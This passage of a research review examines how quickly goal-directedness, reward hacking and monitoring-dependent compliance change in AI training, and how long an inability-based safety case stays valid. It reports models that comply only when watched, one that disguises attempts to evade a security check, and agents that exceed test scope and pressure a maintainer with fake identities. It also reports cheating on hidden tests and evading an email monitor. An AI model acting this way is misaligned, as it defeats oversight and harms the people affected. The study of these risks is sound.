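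Some of the increase reflects ability. In the more complicated settings, the earlier models had trouble making any progress, and a model that cannot operate the tools cannot exploit the loophole. All six reasoning models tested at both low and high effort exploited loopholes more often at high effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Reinforcement learning teaches models to reason for longer, so the later models might have found more loopholes without becoming any more willing to use them. The GD score includes a comparison with the model's own capabilities to avoid this kind of confusion, but these tests do not.

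The comparison also doesn't show how exploitation changed between its two endpoints. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ask whether exploitation rises smoothly or jumps at certain points in training, but leave the question to future work. The answer matters more than the total increase to a developer who tested the model halfway through a run.

### A sudden onset

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the company had used in real training. According to UK AISI's summary, models that learned to hack these tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. This misbehaviour rose sharply at about the point in training when the models learned to hack.

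An average rate would be misleading in such a case. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, the model discovers a hack at step 600, and its rate of misbehaviour then rises from zero to 20% within 50 steps. The average over the whole run is 0.02 percentage points per step, but the actual rise was 20 times faster. A test at step 590 would find no misbehaviour, and its result would be out of date by step 650. It would be more useful to monitor how often the model hacks its training tasks, because that changes before the rate of misbehaviour or at the same time.

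Anthropic has not disclosed all its training details, so UK AISI rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The paper tracked hacking and misalignment during training and found that the amount and severity of misalignment depended on the set-up. Models told about the hacks in a prompt produced the most extreme examples, while some of those trained on synthetic documents about the hacks misbehaved more often overall. A developer could not safely apply the timing from one of these runs to another.

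Anthropic's study measured whether a model behaved harmfully, not how steadily it pursued a goal. It is relevant to goal-directedness mainly as a warning that a trait the grader never scores can change abruptly when the model finds a new way to earn reward.

### Amplifying an implanted disposition in 20 steps

The fastest measured change occurred in a model that researchers built to be at risk of scheming. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Kimi K2.6 several traits that seem harmless on their own: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to value its own operation as a means to that goal, a tendency to treat rules as means rather than obligations, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training material showed a model behaving differently when monitored.

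They then trained it in three settings where a business rule limited how helpful it could be. In the sales setting, for instance, the rule was to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. They rewarded both the quality of the model's work and its compliance with the rule. The model could find out that someone was monitoring every training episode, so always complying earned the same reward as complying only when watched.

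The oversight flip is the rate of compliance when monitored minus the rate when unmonitored. After at most 20 training steps, the average flip over four runs rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in the sales setting. In a programming setting, where the rule was to skip error-checking for users who did not pay, it rose from 0.01 to 0.61. In a setting where the model had to withhold answers on sensitive topics, it rose from 0.18 to 0.43.

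Dividing each increase by 20 gives at least 4.3, 3.0 and 1.3 percentage points per step. The grader directly rewarded compliance in monitored episodes, so the model had a strong incentive to learn it, and 20 steps was enough. The grader did not reward the failure of this compliance to carry over to unmonitored episodes. The figures therefore show how quickly a model can learn to follow a rule where it is rewarded without following it elsewhere. A trait that receives no direct reward, such as persistence, could spread much more slowly.

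As a control, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave another copy of Kimi K2.6 only the examples about tool use and the consequences of oversight, without the implanted goals, and then put it through the same reinforcement learning. In two settings, its behavior did not depend on monitoring. In the third it did to some extent, but its reasoning indicated that it was trying to follow the company's policy rather than protect itself from overseers. They conclude that reinforcement learning did not produce the effect alone, but amplified a disposition they had already implanted. However, the control had much less prior training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the implanted traits' content from that of the amount of training.

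A flip does not prove scheming. Before reinforcement learning, the control's flip in the sales setting was 0.35, compared with 0.10 for the model with the implanted traits. A model may also have a large flip because it has learned to follow a rule in monitored episodes but not yet in unmonitored ones. The researchers therefore also relied on the models' written reasoning. The share of monitored episodes in which a model complied because of what overseers might do rose from 2–26%, depending on the setting, to 92–100%. An AI classifier labeled the models' reasons for complying, and no one has yet validated it against human judgments.

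The results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. In the programming setting, one of the four runs stopped early with a flip of 0.02, which means the other three averaged about 0.81. In the setting with sensitive topics, the flips ranged from 0.26 to 0.71. In some runs in both settings, the flip peaked early and then shrank with more training, as the model began to comply whether or not anyone was watching. Twenty training steps are too few to show whether the flip would eventually have disappeared. If so, a developer who tested only at the end of training could miss a more dangerous period in the middle.

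The increase in covert behaviour reproduced fully on Qwen3.8-27B and partly on the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, but not on the Nemotron models. In Kimi K2.6, it carried over between the three closely similar settings but not to tests of whether a model schemes to preserve itself. In one of those tests, the agent summarises a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent. The agent misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 4.5–11% afterwards, so training, if anything, reduced this kind of covert behaviour.

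For a safety case, perhaps the most worrying part is the model's state just before reinforcement learning. Its flip in the programming setting was 0.01, slightly lower than the control's 0.02, so a tester who used only that setting would have had no reason to think it differed from an ordinary model. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also ran standard safety benchmarks and thought the results were unlikely to lead a developer to discard the model. A nearly clean result can become obsolete within 20 steps if the model already has the right mixture of motives. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces that mixture, because the researchers chose the traits to produce this behaviour. They also selected the task versions in which the model's early compliance most often came from reasoning about oversight.

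### Training that pushes the other way

Reinforcement learning does not have to make a model worse. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual data alone with the same amount of compute.

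The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, scheming and reward hacking. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three of the declines. In another version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. Such a small change to the data had effects far outside its subject, so it is hard to predict a trait from the amount of reinforcement learning without knowing what the training rewarded.

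This is good evidence that developers can influence the direction of change, but it does not show that the traits improved during training, because the researchers compared two differently trained models rather than one model at two points in its training. If ordinary training raised the rate of deception by 15 points and the added data removed nine of them, deception would still have risen by six. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest that a reward-seeking model could learn from such training that graders like honesty, and then do well on tests of honesty without having become more honest where no grader is present. The transfer from health to coding makes a narrow version of this less likely, but a model that tries to please graders in general could show the same transfer.

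The persistence in the paper's title also differs from the kind that an argument from low goal-directedness depends on. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour survived hostile prompts and further training on harmful examples, and found that it held up better than in the comparison model. They did not test how long a model keeps working towards a goal. A model that sticks to its values under pressure may well be more goal-directed than one that does not. If so, the training would weaken the claim that the model cannot scheme but strengthen the claim that it would not want to.

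### Which results give a rate

Few of these studies report both a change and the amount of training that produced it.

| Study | Trait measured | Amount of training | Change | Can a rate be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Reward-seeking | Early to late in one run; main text gives no steps or compute | Gap in promise-breaking rose from 16 to 78 points | No, only a direction |
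| vigji, Olmo 3 | Reward-seeking | Before and after reinforcement learning | No effect found | No |
| *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* | Mentions of being in a test | About three more weeks | Roughly doubled | Yes, per week, for one model family |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, four pairs | Specification gaming | All the training between two released models | Rose by 32–170% | No, only a total for each pair |
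| MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic models | Misalignment in unrelated tests | Before and after the model learned to hack | Sharp rise | An average over the run would mislead |
| Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 | Oversight flip | At most 20 steps | 0.10 to 0.95, 0.01 to 0.61 and 0.18 to 0.43 | Yes, at least 1.3–4.3 points per step, for a model with implanted traits |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, OpenAI model | Performance on 53 alignment and benefit tests | 5% of the data replaced, same compute | 9.1 points better than the comparison model | No, it compares two models and not two moments |

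## What changed between model generations and in real use

Safety arguments based on low goal-directedness depend most on how long a model keeps trying, but studies of single training runs rarely record this. Comparisons between successive models give more evidence, although each new model differs from the last in several ways at once.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction in their working environment. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the new model often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its permitted limits.

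In one internal test, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on an internal channel. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results publicly, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its result. Earlier models had given up on getting past the restrictions.

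OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence. Skill probably contributed too, since the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and an earlier model might have searched for an hour and found nothing. But the weakness in the restrictions was presumably already there. The restrictions may have seemed adequate only because no model had spent long trying to get past them. If so, OpenAI's safeguards had been relying on low persistence, and nobody had written that assumption down.

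In another case, the model tried to get other participants' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt to avoid detection. It was open about this with the user in both its comments and its written reasoning.

The model planned over several steps and deceived an automated check, but it was doing a job that someone had given it and did not hide its methods from that person. By Balesni and colleagues' definition, this is not scheming. The incidents show persistence at a user's task and give no evidence that the model had a hidden goal of its own. If such a model did have a hidden goal, though, its developer could no longer expect it to drop the goal at the first obstacle.

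OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this, and the company paused access. It had designed those tests for models that work for shorter periods, and a test that ends after 20 minutes cannot record what a model does after 50 minutes at the same obstacle. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. OpenAI described selected incidents but did not report how many sessions were free of them, so its account does not show how often they occurred.

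One of the repairs complicates the argument from low goal-directedness. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore have come from a model that kept pursuing its objective but forgot the limits on how to do so. A developer might cite poor memory for instructions as a reason why a model can't scheme, but here it made the model less safe. Fixing it removes that reason, because a model that can remember an instruction for ten hours can probably remember a plan of its own for as long.

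### The UK evaluation

Eight days after OpenAI published its account, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the change. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

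Permissions explain much of this. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that saying such an agent has gone rogue can obscure the decisions people made when they set up the test.

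Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, puts more weight on agents from several developers repeatedly taking useful but unauthorised routes. The UK case partly supports this view. Some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Open internet access made that behaviour possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent carried on after a setback.

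The models also differed under broadly similar permissions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 may have been more persistent, better at hacking or less inclined to respect unstated limits, and the faulty prompts may have been spread unevenly across the models. The evaluation is therefore relevant to both persistence and permissions, but it does not measure how much each contributed.

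As in OpenAI's case, the agents were trying to complete the task they were given. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. This is a problem for any safety argument based on how long a single agent persists, because a project can apparently outlast the agent that began it, even if each agent stops after a few hours.

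### Time horizons and how fast they grow

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to each model's chance of success against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

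METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish, or their time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year. This rate fits METR's older figures reasonably well. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Getting from there to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about 15 months at the current rate.

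The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But a constant doubling time doesn't mean models are improving at a constant rate. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

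Horizons in real use may also be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reports that between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observes internally, and that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of model ability, so part of the gap could come from that conversion.

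OpenAI's figures hint that agents became more persistent. In March, agents succeeded on the longer tasks 57% as often as on the shorter ones, and by October 76% as often, so doubling a task's length reduced their success rate by a smaller proportion. But the staff may also have changed which long tasks they gave to agents, which could produce the same figures.

### Why a time horizon is only a rough guide to persistence

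METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 40-hour horizon may therefore never have worked for 40 hours.

Time horizons also combine skill with persistence. Suppose an agent meets a setback, on average, once in every five hours' worth of human work, and gives up each time. Its 50% horizon is then about 3.5 hours. The horizon doubles to 6.9 hours if training halves the number of setbacks, or if it teaches the agent to recover from half of them. The agent's persistence changes only in the second case, but METR's chart would look the same in both. The GD score tries to separate skill from persistence by comparing a model's results with its own skills, which time horizons don't do.

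Many failures seem to come from missing skills. METR gives a model six attempts at each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of losing track of the task on every attempt, all six results would have matched on only about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. The repeated failures therefore seem to depend on the task, which a missing skill explains more naturally than a general tendency to give up.

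Cheating complicates the measure further. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same software, including attempts to get at a task's hidden tests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is awkward for a safety case, because a model that works hard to get around the rules scores lower than one that works equally hard within them.

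Most of METR's tasks can also be checked automatically, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Scheming over a long period would presumably depend on judgement, such as whom to deceive and when to wait, and the model would have no test suite to show whether its plan was working. A horizon of a working week on software tasks may therefore overstate how long a model could sustain a scheme.

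### Growth in reinforcement learning

If outcome-based reinforcement learning is making models more persistent, growth in that training should help predict how persistent later models will be. The public estimates give its size only at particular moments, not its yearly growth rate. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts all post-training (the training that follows text prediction, including reinforcement learning) at about 5% of pre-training compute for the Chinese developer Qwen. Google probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and increased the amount for Gemini 3. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, it cannot grow much faster than the developer's total compute, so any rise in persistence that depends on it might slow.

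The supply of training tasks is growing as well. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell training environments, including copies of well-known websites and working versions of office software. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. Developers want more tasks and more kinds of task, and Apollo Research and its co-authors expect general strategies to spread under those conditions.

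No comparable public figure seems to exist for changes in the length of training tasks, and the number of tasks alone is not enough to determine how much practice a model has had at persisting.

### Evidence that failures become less coherent

The strongest evidence against a steady rise in goal-directedness comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the same wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

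error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the runs, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Variance is the scatter between runs. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Hard questions take more reasoning and could have caused this pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

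Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

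If advanced models fail in this way, their failures will resemble industrial accidents more than plots. A scheming model has to favour the same wrong objective across many decisions, and random errors would tend to expose or derail the scheme. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. A model with a settled plan to avoid shutdown would probably have been more consistent.

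Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable, which weakens this conclusion. If a model's programs pass a certain test half the time, and a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, its error is 0.50. Bias² and variance each contribute 0.25, so its incoherence is 0.50. If training raises the pass rate to 90%, the error falls to 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance. Incoherence has risen to 0.90, even though the model now does what it was asked far more consistently. This effect cannot explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, which were about equally accurate, but it shows that a model can pursue a goal effectively and still make incoherent errors.

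Hägele and colleagues also measure consistency between separate runs, whereas a model needs consistency within a single run to carry out a scheme. In the UK evaluation, Mythos 5 went out of scope in only about a fifth of its runs, so its misbehaviour varied a great deal between runs. But in the most serious run, it kept working towards the same end and changed its methods when they failed. A developer with thousands of copies of a model in use would have to worry about the few that behave like this.

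Hägele and colleagues themselves give another reason for caution. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that where the training objective differs from what developers intended, consistent pursuit of the wrong objective could come to account for most errors in more capable models. The late o3 checkpoint in Højmark and colleagues' promise task mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, which looks more like pursuit of a wrong objective than a random failure.

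Later models may also be better at correcting themselves. In the experiments, allowing more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, and averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent often can't average its actions because it can't undo them, but it can check its work and return to its instructions. The models in the study date from 2025. OpenAI has since trained a model to retain its instructions through long sessions, which is a correction of this kind. It is not yet known whether that model's errors are less incoherent, but the same method could test this.

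### What a comparison between generations can show

A new model usually comes with new training data, a different size, revised safety training and new software around it. OpenAI's long-running model was more persistent than its predecessors, but it had also been trained for a different purpose and was better at mathematics. METR chooses the software for each model it tests from several options, so the models on a single time-horizon chart can differ in software too. Anyone who uses such a chart to measure the effect of reinforcement learning is assuming that the other changes mattered little.

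Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement. If so, differences among these models cannot come from pre-training, although safety training and tools still changed. Testers could control for more by running old and new models in the same software, with the same permissions and time limits, and by measuring each model's skill at the separate parts of a task. Because they would still be comparing finished products, they would need checkpoints to find out when during training a difference appeared.

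Still, a difference between generations is enough to show that a test result no longer applies. OpenAI could see that tests designed for earlier models no longer covered its new one without knowing whether data, size or reinforcement learning had made it more persistent. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A developer does need to know the cause to predict the next change, because a trend driven by reinforcement learning will continue only while that training keeps growing, whereas better software could cause a jump as soon as someone installs an update.

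## Estimating how long the argument stays valid

A developer who finds that a model is not very goal-directed today also needs to know how long that will stay true. There seems to be no established method for working this out. The rule below is only an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter:

validity window = (threshold − upper bound of current score) / fastest plausible rate − delay between test and decision

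The threshold is the score at which the developer could no longer claim that the model is unable to scheme. The upper bound is the highest score consistent with the test results. It is needed because a measured 0.50 from a few dozen runs might reflect a true value of 0.60. Dividing the gap between the upper bound and the threshold by the fastest plausible rate of increase gives the shortest time in which the model could plausibly reach the threshold. Subtracting the delay between the test and any action on its result gives the time left when someone acts.

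Suppose the threshold is 0.80, the upper bound is 0.60 and two months pass between the test and the decision. If the score can rise by at most 0.02 a month, the window is 0.20/0.02 − 2, or eight months. At 0.05 a month, the window is two months, and at 0.10 the result expires on the day of the decision. This time limit applies only if the model is trained further or the software it runs in changes. Otherwise, its score should stay the same.

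More testing can extend the time the argument stays valid by lowering the upper bound on the score. If the measured score is 0.50 with a margin of error of 0.10, four times as many runs would halve the margin and lower the bound from 0.60 to 0.55. That adds two and a half months if the score rises by 0.02 per month, but only one month if it rises by 0.05 per month.

### Why a straight line can mislead

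The rule divides by a constant rate, but a trait that spreads through selection grows slowly while it is rare and then speeds up. Suppose a model shows some trait in 2% of attempts and the odds double every month. After one month, the trait appears in 3.9% of attempts. A developer who draws a straight line through those two points would expect the trait to reach 50% after about 25 months, but it gets there in about 5.6 months, when the line predicts only 13%.

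For a trait of this kind, the developer should count doublings of the odds instead of percentage points. Sampling error then matters a great deal. If testers see the trait in two of 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. At that starting rate, it would reach 50% in only 3.7 months, and a two-month delay would use up more than half of that time.

A straight line can also be too pessimistic. If a trait's rate rises from 60% to 75% in a month, a straight line predicts 90% after one more month, but if the odds keep doubling every month, reaching 90% takes about a month and a half. The more dangerous error is overestimating the time left, which happens early, when the rate is low and the results look most reassuring.

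Neither formula covers a sudden onset, such as the sharp rise in misbehaviour when Anthropic's models learned to hack their training tasks. The growth curve describes the share of attempts that show a trait, and nobody has shown that goal-directedness scores follow the same curve.

### How much is known about each input

The threshold is the least certain input, because nobody has established how much goal-directedness a model needs to scheme. Researchers have had trouble setting thresholds even for abilities that are easier to define. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues) treats Google DeepMind's inability case as valid while a model passes fewer than nine of eleven tests of situational awareness or fewer than four of five tests of stealth. The paper calls the exact numbers "somewhat arbitrary". The team wanted to compare models'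 stealth with the top 5% of people, but used the top half because some tests had only five human participants.

They did check whether other choices would have changed the conclusion. When they counted a situational awareness test as passed at a 10% success rate instead of 20%, the best model's total rose from three to four. A lower standard for stealth raised the stealth total from two to three, one short of the limit. A developer could check a goal-directedness threshold the same way. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the eight-month window to three months and the two-month window to zero.

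A threshold for one particular use is easier to defend than one for scheming in general. Suppose a model could do serious damage in some deployment only by getting past five separate barriers, and the developer wants no more than a 5% chance that it would keep trying through all five. If the model decides independently at each barrier, its chance of continuing at each one must stay below about 55%. Suppose tests show that it currently continues at most 30% of the time. If the odds of continuing double every month, that chance could reach 55% in about six weeks, before a two-month decision process finishes. If the odds grow by 20% a month, it would take almost six months, leaving almost four after the decision process ends.

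Assuming independence can understate how often a model persists through all five barriers. A model that gives up immediately in 70% of runs and never gives up in the other 30% also has a 30% chance of continuing past the first barrier, but it has the same chance of persisting through all five. Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK evaluation was similarly uneven. Testers therefore need to measure persistence over whole runs as well as at single obstacles.

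No one appears to have measured how fast GD scores rise during agentic training, so any estimate has to come from the rate at which a related trait changes, and those rates vary greatly. If GD scores rose at the fastest pace measured for Kimi K2.6's oversight flip, a score would go from 0.60 to 0.80 in about five training steps, though researchers had implanted traits in that model beforehand. Olmo 3's mentions of being in a test doubled in three weeks, which is closer to the monthly doubling in the examples.

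Changing the mixture of training tasks can also change the rate immediately. A rate measured from ten checkpoints of a run on short coding problems is not a measurement of the rate in a run that adds day-long research projects. A better controller can have a similar effect without any training.

A new model can also bring a large change all at once. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on a general index of ability, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google had released no model above its smaller Flash class for more than seven months before Argon. The rise averages about three points a month, but anyone who assessed only those two models saw all 23 points at once. The index does not measure goal-directedness, although Artificial Analysis attributes part of the gain to stronger agentic capabilities.

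The delay is the easiest input to measure, but it can be longer for outsiders than for the developer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, said the next detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available. A customer or regulator who waits for such a report has less time left before the argument stops being valid.

### When the window is zero

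If the upper bound already reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot defend any threshold for the intended use, there is no window in which the argument stays valid. Nor can a window extend past a change for which nobody has a relevant rate, such as a new kind of training task or a controller that the testers never tried. If the model may have done badly on purpose, its score does not give an upper bound. In all these cases, the old result cannot support a claim about the new system, but that does not show that the new system can scheme.

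A developer can still defend a bounded estimate if it continues the same kind of training and has measured the same trait at several checkpoints of a comparable run. Suppose the fastest rise in the earlier run was 0.01 per 100 steps, and the developer doubles that rate to be safe. At the doubled rate, a gap of 0.20 would take 1,000 steps to close. The result would then cover all of a 400-step run but only the first fifth of a 5,000-step run, regardless of how many days those steps take.

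### If other prerequisites are still missing

If scheming requires situational awareness and stealth as well as goal-directedness, a model that becomes persistent may still lack one of the other two. A broader inability argument would then hold until the model has all three. For example, if the windows are two months for goal-directedness, four for situational awareness and ten for stealth, the broader argument would last ten months. But each window has to allow for training that raises all three together.

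The same issue affects the probabilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has each of the three prerequisites. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If they rise together, it can be as high as 50%. An intermediate case is perhaps more realistic. Suppose training is equally likely to transfer broadly, which gives each prerequisite a 90% chance, or not to, which gives each a 10% chance. Each prerequisite still has a 50% chance overall, but if they are independent within each case, the chance of all three is 36.5%.

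Correlation matters most when each prerequisite looks unlikely. If each of the three has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together. A developer who multiplied the three numbers could therefore understate the chance of a capable schemer by a factor of 100.

Training that rewards trying something else after a failure could plausibly improve a model's persistence and its scores on Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness. In one stealth test, a model had to slip secret information into emails, some of which a monitor checked. Phuong and colleagues found that in its successful attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to repeated failures by questioning its strategy and testing how the monitor worked. In the situational awareness tests, models often failed because they did not notice a restriction or did not try to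 change the settings that caused it, and they did far better when told about those settings. The link to training is an inference from how models behaved in a few tests, and measuring all three traits at successive checkpoints would test it better.

Arguing that a model lacks situational awareness may already be a weak fallback for leading models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. DeepMind's tests measure a broader skill, finding and using facts about one's own deployment, so a model can suspect it is being tested and still fail most of them.

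It is sometimes hard to tell which premise a change in behaviour weakens. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3.1 than in Gemini 3.0. A commenter on that post asked whether the newer model was better at recognising opportunities to scheme or less well aligned. Better recognition would weaken the argument that the model is unable to scheme, while worse alignment would weaken the separate claim that it is not inclined to.

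### How Google DeepMind's inability case aged

Google has tested stealth and situational awareness across several generations of Gemini, so its inability case is the best available example of how long such a safety argument stays valid, even though it does not rely on low goal-directedness.

The headline results from the 2025 tests of Gemini 2.5 were two passes out of five for stealth and three out of eleven for situational awareness, but these totals come from different models. The 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two tests of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer on reasoning, passed three situational awareness tests.

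Deep Think's results also show that a pass count can hide large differences between models. One stealth test asks a digital assistant to make its user miss a meeting and then hide the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Deep Think scored 65, while the top human participants averaged 76. Deep Think still failed, but it closed about four-fifths of the gap between Pro and those participants. It was also the only model to pass another test, in which a customer support agent has to work out when it can break rules without getting caught. The detailed results therefore show three stealth tests passed by at least one model, although Phuong and colleagues report two in their text. But Deep Think never succeeded on the email test that Pro narrowly passed, so it was not consistently better at stealth.

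According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed two of five stealth tests, including one that needed human participants. Google probably left that test out for Gemini 3 Pro. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed one of the other four, and the scores don't show a decline.

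That pass was on the email test, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on that test than the Gemini 2.5 models, so its own single pass was presumably on a different one. The total can stay the same even if a newer model does better on one test and worse on another. Under the original rule, the stealth half of the inability case failed once a model passed 80% of the tests, which meant four out of five. If Google kept that rule after dropping a test, a model would have to pass all four, which makes the inability claim harder to overturn.

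Google's Pro models went from two passes to three on situational awareness in about eight months. At that rate, they would not reach the limit of nine for another four years. A developer would be unwise to rely on that forecast, because Deep Think's score on one stealth test differed so much from that of another model in the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also missed a third pass by only two percentage points, so the increase could reflect a very small improvement.

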